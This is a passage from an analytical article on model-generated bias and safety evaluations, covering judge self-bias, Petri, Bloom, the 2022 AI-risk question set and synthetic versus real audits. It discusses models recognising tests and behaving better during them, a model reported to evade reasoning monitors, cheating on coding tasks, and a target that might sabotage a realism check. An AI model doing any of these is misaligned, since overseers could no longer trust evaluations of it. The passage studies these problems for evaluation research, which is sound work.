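fitness = bias × (6 − relevance) / 5 × (6 − acknowledgement) / 5 × (1 − refusal / 2).

Relevance and acknowledgement, also rated from 1 to 5, lower the score when the question called for different answers or when the model openly discussed the bias. Refusal is 1 if the bias came from refusing one of the groups. The program kept the high-scoring questions, and GPT-5 mini revised or replaced others over several rounds. Six smaller models answered the questions during this search, and nine leading models from 2025 took the finished test.

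GPT-5, from the same company as the generator and judge, had the lowest bias score on sex, with 1.41 against 1.50 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude had the lowest scores on race (1.47 against GPT-5's 1.66) and religion (1.43 against 1.48). The standard deviations were 0.05 to 0.07, so only the gap on race is clearly larger than chance would produce.

Staab and colleagues ran several checks for self-bias:

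- Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the answers on sex again. Its scores were close to GPT-5 mini's and slightly higher on average, for GPT-5's answers as well as for those of the Chinese model Kimi K2. This is good evidence that GPT-5 mini did not favour its own family as a judge, at least on sex.
- Models did not show significantly more bias on questions from their own "generator family". But the term refers here to the model whose answers guided the search. GPT-5 mini wrote every question, so this check can't detect an advantage for the author's family.
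- People rated some of the answers, and 47 raters remained after the team removed those who failed an attention check or gave nearly constant scores. They differed from the judge about as much as from each other. But they read summaries by GPT-5.2, so they could not notice anything that GPT-5.2 had left out.

None of these checks covers the questions dropped during the search. If GPT-5 mini fails to detect some kind of bias, questions that reveal it get low scores and are dropped. A second judge applied at the end can reject questions that GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged, but it cannot recover the dropped ones.

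*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) also selects its test cases by how the answers are classified. A model rewrites each prompt until an answer counts as unsafe, with up to five attempts, and the final set contains only the 262 prompts that produced such an answer. Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in five harmless answers is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. One of the permitted rewrites also asks directly for differences between protected groups, and an answer to that question can be unbiased.

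In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.2 built the prompts, inserted the personal characteristics, checked the quality and scored the open-ended answers for bias. Experts audited a sample, and the paper reports human scores next to GPT-5.2's for some comparisons. These checks let readers see where GPT-5.2 and people disagree, but they do not make its roles independent.

### Choosing a different judge

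If an auditor can assign only one role to a different model, the results on exam questions and translation suggest that it should be the judge's. Picking a judge from another company, as is usually advised, may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of judges, cites evidence that judges prefer answers from their own model family and from other models that behave like them.

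A second model can correct some of a judge's errors. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), the judge Qwen2.5-72B got only 66.5% of factual questions right when the prompt included a misleading appeal to authority. A check by a model of the same family raised this to 74%. GPT-4o was a better checker on three of the four kinds of bias compared. The best checker depended on the kind of bias, and no model tested resisted every kind. These are biases of judgement, such as deferring to the user's opinion, so the result applies only indirectly to social stereotypes.

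Hiding who wrote an answer may also help. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied a task with no right answer, as in many bias audits. Ten models rated sets of story requirements that they and other models had picked from a common list, so writing style could not reveal which model had picked a set. Without labels, the models did not favour their own sets. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had picked it. An auditor should therefore remove model names from everything the judge sees, although this does not hide the recognisable style of real answers.

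A judge from another company may also share the social bias under test. *BiasScope* (2026) lists several such biases, including higher scores for answers that fit gender stereotypes. The list is the starting point for the paper's search for biases and does not show how common each one is.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* uses a statistical model in which each score depends partly on the grader, for example on whether the grader is a person or a language model. It estimates the grader's bias together with the result of interest. An auditor could add a term for cases in which the judge and the target model belong to the same family, to test whether the judge favours models from its own family. Finding a bias that all the model judges share would also require human scores.

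Yashwant and colleagues recommend using separate model families to write and score résumés. Their own example did not need this separation because they ranked applicants with an embedding model, which writes no text and so cannot favour its own writing. They do not establish whether a different evaluator would change the amount of bias detected.

### Mixing generators

Yuan and colleagues also tried to remove self-bias from the tests. Their method has four steps:

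1. Every generator draws on a common list of topics, merged from all the generators' lists.
2. The generators paraphrase each other's questions.
3. Each generator sees the others' answers before it settles its answer key.
4. The final test mixes questions from all the generators and takes more from those whose results agree with the rest.

| Mathematics test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
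|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| With an equal mix of generators | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| With a weighted mix | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Mixing questions from several generators accounts for most of the reduction in self-bias, and much of that effect is dilution. With three generators, only a third of the questions come from the model being tested. Self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Adding weighting with three generators lowered it only to 0.030, so an auditor with a few generators can leave weighting out.

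Another option is to generate extra texts and keep the most varied ones. Xu and colleagues kept 50 of 200. GPT-4.1's self-bias from writing the texts was −0.30 with the 50 most repetitive texts and −0.20 with the 50 most varied, and Claude's disappeared with the varied set. But when GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, the filter made no significant difference. The researchers suggest paraphrasing as well, but warn that the paraphrasing model may add its own bias.

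All these remedies rely on the generators having different faults. The weighting method shows the danger most clearly, because it uses the mixture of tests in place of a human-written test. It starts with equal weights and calculates each model's average score over all the tests. It then reweights each test by how closely its scores correlate with those averages, and repeats this until the weights settle. Suppose an auditor applied the method to disparities, with four generators and three target models, and only generator 4 wrote cases that resemble real ones.

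| Target model | Generators 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Generator 4 | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | 6 points | 2.25 points |
| B | 2 points | 4 points | 2.5 points |
| C | 3 points | 2 points | 2.75 points |

The disparities from generator 4 fall from A to C, while the averages rise. The correlation between them is −1, so generator 4 loses almost all its weight in the first round. The weighted result then ranks A as the fairest model, although A is the most biased. An equal mix would give the same ranking, but it would keep generator 4's suite, which is the only sound one.

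Models from different companies share associations. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini write code with similar biases on the same personal characteristics. If five of the *StereoTales* models, all of which put non-binary characters in the arts, pool their topics, paraphrase each other's cases and correct each other's verdicts, the association will remain after every step. The auditor should still publish each generator's results separately. Agreement between generators can't prove that a suite is sound, but a result that differs from the others is a reason to read that generator's cases.

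### A developer's own audit

AI companies sometimes use their own models to grade their products. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers and those of five other models. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposite political sides, mostly on American issues. Anthropic describes how it chose the tasks and topics but doesn't say whether a model helped write the prompts.

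The main measure is even-handedness, the share of pairs in which both sides got similarly helpful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader put two rivals slightly ahead of both Claude models, so it did not simply favour its own answers. Claude may still have a subtler advantage, because Anthropic trains it towards the company's own idea of even-handedness and the grader may apply the same idea to every model.

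The models also ran under different conditions. The Claude models had their usual system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which tells them to be politically even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. This difference could affect the ranking, whichever model did the grading.

As a check, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 graded a smaller set of answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. These percentages look better than they are, because most pairs were even-handed and two graders would often agree by chance. The technical notes, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, therefore include a corrected figure, Cohen's kappa:

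κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.76 with Opus 4.1 and 0.55 with GPT-5. If the kappa for GPT-5 describes the same ratings as the 92% agreement, chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement. The lower kappa for GPT-5 suggests that another company's model is the stricter check. Models agreed with each other more than people did, possibly because they apply the instructions more consistently or because they share assumptions that people do not.

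The company lowered Claude's cut-off on the measure of acknowledging opposing views from 0.5 to 0.1 so that its grades would better match GPT-5's. Some adjustment was reasonable because the two graders' outputs take different forms, but it makes their agreement on that measure less informative.

The graders disagreed most about the even-handedness of Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted answers that were neutral in tone but avoided the request, or pairs in which one side got a clearly better argument. Claude marked these pairs down. Claude's grading seems closer to the stated aim of equal help for both sides, but the disagreement shows that how far Llama 4 falls behind depends partly on the grader. Anthropic has published the prompts and the grading instructions, so other auditors can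 repeat the test with a grader they choose.

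## Model-written safety evaluations compared with human-written ones

An older set of safety questions from Anthropic allows a direct comparison of human-written and generated tests, because people wrote about a third of it and a language model wrote the rest.

### The 2022 questions about AI risk

The set dates from 2022 and contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as whether a model seeks power, wants to survive or would cooperate with copies of itself. Crowd workers wrote a third of the questions. Claude-0.5, an early internal model at Anthropic, wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked. One question is whether the model thinks it will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help. The target model answers with a single letter, and its score in each category is the share of answers that show the behaviour. The test is crude because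 it records only the model's answers about what it would do.

In 2024 a team in a training programme for AI safety researchers compared the human-written and model-written questions in the set. Scores on the two parts differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku, though they should be similar if both parts measure the same thing equally well. The largest gap was in the power-seeking category, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, so an auditor's conclusion about Haiku would have depended on which questions they used.

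A labelling mistake may explain much of that 63-point gap. The team also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted, so the harmless answer counted as the harmful one. They do not say which questions were affected, or whether they corrected the keys before calculating the scores. Correcting them would change the 88% to 12% if only the generated questions were affected, or the 25% to about 75% if only the human-written ones were. Either correction would leave a gap of about 13 points, but would lower Haiku's average gap across the 16 categories only from 23 to about 20 points. The two sets of questions would still give different results, since the differences were statistically significant in at least 14 categories.

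The generated questions had other errors. Some answer options contained hints, such as "(CORRECT)" or a note that the system was seeking power. Some entries had no question, others had several, and a few questions appeared more than ten times. The team thinks the generator was repeating patterns from its training data, not trying to help other models pass. The hints still make the test less reliable, because the target model can use them to identify the answer the tester is looking for.

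The human-written and generated questions also differed in form. The human-written ones always ended with "Answer:" and sometimes had up to eight options, while the generated ones never ended that way and had only two. In the power-seeking category, a simple classifier using sentence embeddings distinguished the two kinds with 99% accuracy, although the researchers found this hard to do by reading them.

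### Which questions to trust

The generator may not be the cause of the gap. The team also had GPT-4o mini rate the quality of every question from 1 to 10, and the model-written questions averaged 8.1, compared with 7.2 for the human-written ones. The examples that Anthropic's own researchers had written to prompt the generator averaged 7.5. Crowd workers can be careless too, so a question isn't a sound standard just because a person wrote it.

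The rating can itself be circular. The team chose a judge from a different company to avoid self-bias, but models from different companies may share a bias toward long, fluent questions. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for wordy text and sensitivity to the phrasing of the judge's prompt among the known faults of model judges. The team later generated a new set and discarded every question that the judge scored below 7. This necessarily raised the average, from 8.1 to 8.5, because the same judge's scores were used both to filter the questions and to calculate the average.

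A further experiment gives better evidence about the cause of the gap. The team had a more capable model rewrite the questions, using Anthropic's original instructions and examples. Scores on the new questions came within 2 to 3 points of scores on the human ones, but only when the generator also received topics that a program had extracted from the human questions, such as the appeal of power, supervising other people and the American presidency. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from what the questions were about. A bias audit has the same problem when it uses the wrong mix of cases.

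Copying the human topics makes the scores agree without showing that either set is valid. If the crowd workers wrote too often about the presidency, the generated questions will also cover it too often. The team left the human topics out of its final set to get more variety, so the close match in scores does not apply to that set.

### Limit testing

The team also proposed a *limit test*, which does not treat human questions as the standard. The auditor tells a model to answer in the most power-seeking way it can, and then in the least power-seeking way. If the questions are clear and correctly labelled, the score should fall from 100% to 0%.

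| Score when told to seek power | Score when told to avoid it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Clear questions and correct labels |
| 60% | 40% | Confusing questions, some wrong labels or refusals |
| 0% | 100% | Inverted answer key |

The team ran the test with GPT-4o mini. The team's new questions gave a wider range than the older ones in most categories, but the categories about self-awareness did poorly. Many of the "unaware" answers in those categories were things only a human would say, such as "I love eating spicy food!", and the model did not choose them even when told to. The researchers concluded that these questions needed a different design. Many of the other questions the model got wrong had also confused the researchers or were mislabeled.

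The model used for the check can also cause a narrow range. Claude models often refused to answer questions about manipulation, and a weak model may not understand the behaviour well enough to imitate it. Better instructions widened the range by up to 35 points in some categories.

A wide range alone does not show that a question is good. Questions with an obviously harmful option are the easiest to answer on command, but also the easiest for a model to recognise as a test. In a bias audit, a limit test would catch reversed labels but not a shortage of borderline cases. A model told to discriminate as much as possible can reject even an outstanding older applicant, so a suite of outstanding applicants would pass the limit test but miss a milder bias.

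### When disagreement is a discovery

A generated test may also disagree with human-written ones because it has found something new. If the two always agreed, generated tests would save labour but add no knowledge. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% cover only risks their makers had defined in advance. Only two looked for risks nobody had foreseen, and the review gives the 2022 work on model-written questions as an example.

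Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, made disagreement an explicit goal. They had GPT-4 propose topics in a subject such as economics and write questions about each, with Wikipedia articles to work from. A second model answered without the articles, and GPT-4 used the scores to look for harder topics. After eight rounds of five topics each, the program chose the topic with the highest value of

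novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation.

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. To measure novelty, the program uses a regression to predict each model's accuracy on the new test from its accuracy on existing tests. Then

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy.

A novelty of 0 means that the existing tests already predict how the models will rank. The table shows the rank correlations for three subjects.

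| Subject | Human-written tests | AutoBencher tests |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Economics | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Science | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The average fall was 0.27, caused partly by questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on the human-written economics tests but sixteenth on Fordism, while OpenChat-3.5, a much smaller model, rose from eighth to second.

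Errors in the answer key can raise the formula's score as easily as real discoveries can. If GPT-4 put wrong answers in the key, models that share its mistakes would score higher, which could raise both novelty and separation. The Wikipedia articles make such errors less likely, and human raters found wrong answers in only about 5% of the questions, and 3% in economics. But the models' accuracies in economics were on average only 2.6 points from their mean, so a few bad questions could change the ranking, and a fall of ten places may reflect a small difference in accuracy.

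A question can also have a correct answer but test the wrong thing. One of AutoBencher's published examples, under the topic "Probability of two dependent events", asks for the chance of rolling a one and then getting tails on a coin. The given answer, about 0.083, is correct, but the two events are independent, so the question has poor content validity. The human raters also judged whether questions were important, and they rated AutoBencher's about the same as those in MMLU, a widely used human-written exam. That rating would not show whether a question matched its topic.

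A tester can test whether a surprising result is real by having a different generator write new questions on the same topic and asking people to check the questions' answers and relevance. Gemini Pro probably lacks knowledge of Fordism if it still does badly on the new questions, but the original questions were probably at fault if it returns to sixth place. Using new questions matters because the program picked the most unusual of 40 topics, based on about 50 questions each, and some topics will look unusual by chance.

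### Generators that run whole scenarios

AutoBencher's generator wrote single questions, but newer tools have the generator act out entire conversations. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to check whether a coding assistant will alter a test it cannot pass. The generator, called the "auditor", then writes the target model's system prompt, plays the user and invents the output of any software the target tries to use. Anthropic says a judge then scores the conversations and researchers review the results. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

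Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports tests that used several models both to run the conversations and to score them, so one model's habits are less likely to decide the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran 181 instructions on every target model, and three judges from three companies scored every conversation. Each target received 1,086 scores, but because each instruction produced six of them, they carry much less information than 1,086 independent scores would. Anthropic also warns that the level of the scores depends on how many instructions could bring out a given behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". The scores can therefore help compare models, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

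A second tool, Bloom, measures how often a model shows one behaviour that the researcher has already chosen. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, along with any example conversations, and explains what to look for.
2. It writes detailed scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour.
3. It runs each scenario, playing the user and simulating any tools.
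4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. In its published comparison of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.1 carried out all the stages, although some of the models being tested were also Claude models.

Different models can write different tests for political bias from the same instructions. When Gupta and colleagues asked for 100 political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, and Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model did. Results can also depend on which model plays the user. One behaviour the study tested was a tone that grows more cheerful as the conversation goes on. With GPT-5 as the user, a model instructed to behave this way scored only about 1 point higher than a normal one, compared with about 6 points when other models played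 the user.

Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom cannot guarantee that two cases will differ by exactly one word, which counterfactual pairs in bias audits often require. The generator also reacts to the target's answers, so two conversations that at first differ only in a name can soon be about different things. Bloom's mode with fixed, single questions avoids this but gives up the long conversations that make the tool useful.

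### How people have checked these tools

To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared the results with scores from 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Both had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions while studying these two models' mistakes. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores, which helps when the result depends on a cut-off. The 40 conversations were spread over 12 behaviours, which is a small check for a tool that covers any behaviour a researcher can describe.

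The researchers also tested whether Bloom could detect a behaviour known to be present. They told a model to adopt one of ten quirks, such as flattery or defending the moral worth of objects, and hid that instruction from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the normal model promoted itself about as much.

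This works like a limit test for a whole suite and has a similar weakness. The researchers used the same description of the quirk to instruct the altered model and to tell Bloom what to look for, so the experiment shows that Bloom can find a behaviour that closely matches the description it was given. A behaviour that arose in training may take a form the description leaves out, and both the scenarios and the judge could then miss it.

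The ranking of models also depended on the settings. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly four Claude models favoured options labelled as their own. They compared the rankings under different settings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example conversations, but 0.38 when they varied how much the generator and judge reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly all settings, so that finding is more reliable than the order of the other three.

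Human scores can show that a judge rates a conversation much as people do, but not that the conversation is realistic. This has become a serious problem because the target models can often distinguish test conversations from real ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Safety researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* when a model recognises that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. They usually measure it by looking for remarks in the model's written reasoning, such as "this looks like a test". Of the 16 models in the Bloom comparison, only Grok 4 and three Claude models from late 2025 made such remarks regularly.

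Newer models show more signs of knowing when they are being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Transformer. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tested the model before release, concluded that its low rate of misbehaviour was therefore not substantial evidence about whether it was aligned. OpenAI later added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that seeing no failures in the tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

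Counting the remarks in which a model says it is being tested gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without writing it down. OpenAI calls reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario "metagaming", and warns that it may not stay visible as training continues.

Bloom's users can discard conversations in which the target model mentioned a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose a model recognises 40 of 100 scenarios as tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 12 of the other 60. Its misbehaviour rate is 12% overall and 20% in the scenarios it did not recognise. If it mentions the test in only 20 of the 40 cases, discarding those gives 12 out of 80, or 15%, which is still below 20%.

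The same thing can happen in a bias audit, even one that uses counterfactual pairs. A model that recognises one half of a pair as a discrimination test will probably recognise the other half too, and treat both applicants with special care. If its disparity is 4 points in cases it does not recognise as tests and zero in those it does, and it recognises three-quarters of the suite, the audit will report a disparity of 1 point.

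### Why artificial wording makes this worse

Generated text gives a target model an extra clue, because few real users write like a language model. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the conversations a model sees is a test, and that some clue appears in 90% of tests and 3% of real conversations. After seeing this clue, the model should put the chance of a test at

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.03) = 23%.

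The chance is 90% with two independent clues of this strength and 99.6% with three. Artificial wording can therefore turn a suspicion into near-certainty, but removing it from a test with three clues lowers the chance only to 90%.

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an experiment that gave Petri's test generator a tool for imitating how real people write to chatbots. A judge compared pairs of texts, one from a test and one from a real conversation, and the score was how often it mistook the test for the real one. A score of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. For opening messages, the score rose from 23% to 47%, so the tool had almost fixed their wording. The score for whole conversations did not improve. The judge cited unrealistic users less often, but it still noticed that the conversations followed a neat story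 and dealt with harmful subjects.

Real material helps more in coding tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's generator real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. The share of comparisons in which a test passed as real rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the judge called the tests "too clean" less often. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the target model, still cheated on the coding tasks at about the same rate, so more realism does not always change behaviour, at least while most tests are still recognisable.

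Some clues that a prompt is a test come from its subject. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to misclassify real conversations as tests when they involved harmful requests, so such classifications are an imperfect measure of realism. A safety test about a dangerous situation may therefore look like a test however well it is written. Ordinary loan or job applications should have less of this problem, so better wording and real documents may help bias audits more than they help tests of extreme behaviour.

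To remove avoidable clues that a conversation is a test, Petri 2.0 added more background to the researchers' instructions and a filter that makes the generator redo any implausible message before the target sees it. On Claude models, the two changes together cut remarks about being tested by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's staff read the conversations and found a likely reason: the opportunities to misbehave had become so subtle that some models did not notice them. A lower score can therefore come from a weaker test, so testers need to check that the target noticed the opportunity. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the filter is off by default, so published results should state whether it was on.

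The UK AI Security Institute built a more realistic version of Petri that, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Four leading models from 2025 did little better than chance at telling simulated sessions from the institute's own Claude Code sessions. So generated tests can be convincing when they imitate one well-documented setting and the tasks are ordinary.

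A newer method for Petri is more general but brings back circularity, because the target model helps to write its own test. The target criticises each draft message for realism, the generator revises it, and the target picks the version that seems most real. This tripled the rate at which tests passed as real for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, although the rate stayed below 50%. Misbehaviour then rose slightly in Opus 4.8 and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. The method relies on the target reporting its judgements honestly. A model could deliberately leave a telltale clue in place by reporting that the message looked real, then use the clue to recognise the test.

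## Whether synthetic audits agree with audits on real records

Generated cases can pass as real and still lead an audit to measure the wrong disparity. The direct check is to run the same audit on both generated and real cases and compare the results. Few bias audits make this comparison, and the most encouraging one so far concerns politicians and companies, not patients or job applicants.

### Swapping names in generated and natural text

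In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) put the names of different politicians, parties, companies and news sources into the same sentences. The target model then labelled each sentence, for example as positive, neutral or negative. The rest of the sentence was supposed to determine the label, so if the label changed with the name, the model was relying on its associations with that name.

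The natural sentences came from four existing collections of news, tweets, financial text and fact-checked statements. The researchers replaced the original name in each one with a blank. If a sentence contained other clues to the person, such as gender or a specific policy, GPT-5.1 rewrote it without them. GPT-5.1 also wrote the generated sentences, each from a required label and five randomly chosen keywords.

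Each label has a weight, for example 3 for positive, 2 for neutral and 1 for negative. A name's score in one sentence is

score = sum over the labels of (weight × probability that the model gives the label).

The researchers then standardised it against all the other names in the same sentence:

standardised score = (score − average over all names) / standard deviation over all names.

Averaging over the sentences gives each name one bias score for natural text and one for generated text. The table shows how closely the two sets of scores correlate across names. Each range covers English, Russian and Chinese.

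| Natural text | Names swapped | Llama 3 70B, two versions | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 news sentences | Politicians | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| The same news collection | Parties | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.94 |
| 593 tweets | Politicians | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| 383 financial sentences | Companies | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| 1,200 fact-checked statements | News sources | 0.74 to 0.97 | 0.57 to 0.94 |

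This is the strongest evidence that generated text can stand in for natural text in a bias audit. Most of the correlations are above 0.8, and they hold across languages and model families. GPT-5.1 was not one of the target models, so self-bias cannot explain the correlations.

Lum and colleagues found almost no link between a standard test of gender bias and realistic writing tasks, but the two tests gave the models different tasks. Elbouanani and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the source of the text. In their data, changing the task can reverse a bias, as when Israel scored above average on three tasks but well below average when the models judged breaches of international law. So a generated test may replace a natural one if both use the same task, but not if the tasks differ.

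GPT-5.1 helped produce both sets of sentences, which may have made them more alike than generated text and unaltered natural text would be. Their topics may also match by design. One published generated sentence mentions "Corriere della", apparently a fragment of the name of the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, which suggests that some keywords came from the real news collection. Sharing topics also brought the generated and human-written versions of the 2022 safety questions closer.

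The politicians' names also trigger associations unusually easily. Training data contains a great deal about Donald Trump, who had the lowest score of any politician in the main audit, and Jacinda Ardern, who had the highest. Such strong associations could affect a model's output in almost any sentence. A job applicant's first name is a weaker signal, and Karvonen and Marks found that its effect on models depended heavily on context. The main audit's researchers warn against applying their results to open-ended answers, because they tested only short classifications. In English, the two lowest correlations for Llama 3 70B came from the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what people use.

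### Why a high correlation is not enough

Suppose a synthetic audit and an audit on real records each measure the disparity for five groups against a common reference group. The correlation between the two sets of disparities shows whether they rise and fall together, but not whether they are the same size.

| Group | Real records | Synthetic suite |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 1 point |
| B | 4 points | 2 points |
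| C | 6 points | 3 points |
| D | 8 points | 4 points |
| E | 10 points | 5 points |

The correlation is 1. But an auditor who investigates any disparity above 4.5 points would investigate groups C, D and E based on the real records, and only E based on the synthetic suite. Subtracting 3 points from every synthetic figure would leave the correlation at 1, although A and B would appear to be favoured and C would appear to be treated equally.

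Standardising the scores, as Elbouanani and colleagues did, removes most of the information about the size of the differences between them before any correlation is calculated. Suppose three companies score 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 in a natural sentence, and 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 in a generated one. The names affect the model's scores five times as much in the natural sentence, yet the standardised scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 in both. The method is reasonable for ranking names across sentences with different labels, but an auditor cannot use it to find out whether generated text makes a bias look smaller than it is.

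Correlations between audits are also less informative when there are few groups. Elbouanani and colleagues used hundreds of names in their main audit, but many bias audits compare only men and women, or a handful of ethnic groups. With two groups, the correlation is always exactly 1 or −1 unless the groups tie in one of the audits, so it shows only whether the same group scored higher in both. Yuan and colleagues' correlations between generated and human-written exams have a similar limit, and those exams measured accuracy, not bias.

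An auditor can use a measure that also penalises differences in size. One is the concordance correlation coefficient:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of real + variance of synthetic + (difference in averages)²).

For the five groups above, the covariance is 4, the variances are 8 and 2, and the averages are 6 and 3, so the concordance is 8 / (8 + 2 + 9), or 0.42. It would be 1 only if every pair of figures matched. The difference in points for each group is even easier to interpret, and a reader can compare it directly with the threshold for action.

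### Half real, half synthetic

A large medical study had the materials to compare audits on real and synthetic cases directly. In *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar and colleagues reported testing nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment. According to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*, the 32 versions were 31 social identities plus a control, and 500 of the cases came from real patients and 500 were synthetic.

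All the models changed some recommendations depending on the patient's background. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often. But TechTarget, Mount Sinai's announcement *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) and the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* do not give separate results for the real and synthetic halves. These accounts therefore provide good evidence of bias across the mixed set of cases, but no evidence about whether the results from the two halves agree. For example, a pooled disparity of 6 points could mean 6 in each half, or 10 in the synthetic cases and 2 in the real ones.

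The accounts also differ on what the most striking figure measures. TechTarget reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups received recommendations for mental health assessment six to seven times more often than clinically indicated, while the later summary compares them with other groups. A comparison of real and synthetic records would need to use the same measure for both.

Splitting the results into real and synthetic cases would be worthwhile, but 500 of each kind allow only a fairly imprecise comparison. If the disparity has a standard deviation of 30 points from case to case, the standard error is 30 / √500, or about 1.3 points, for each half, and about 1.9 points for the difference between the halves. The 95% interval for that difference would extend about 3.7 points in each direction. A study can therefore be large enough to detect a bias in both halves but too small to show that the two biases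 are about the same size. The real and synthetic cases would also need similar complaints and similar severity, because otherwise a difference between the halves might reflect those factors rather than who wrote the cases.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran 500 physician-validated cases through GPT-5 in a follow-up study, *New Model, Old Risks?*, and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case. Validation by doctors helps check the medical content of the cases, but it does not show whether the model would react as strongly to the same label in a real patient's notes.

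*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* describes another medical study, which tested ten models on synthetic prompts and then checked ChatGPT-4o on real case reports from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised American hospital records. Changing the demographic labels still shifted the model's recommendations, with a reported "bias rate" of 90%, so the original effect is unlikely to be purely an artefact of invented prompts. However, the check covered only one model and tested whether the bias exists, so it provides little evidence about whether the synthetic prompts measured the size of the bias correctly.

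### Real patients with invented names

An audit can also start from real records and invent only what is missing. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took complaints, vital signs, medications, ages and sexes from emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. They made 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex and first name, and had five models rate each patient's urgency from 1 to 5.

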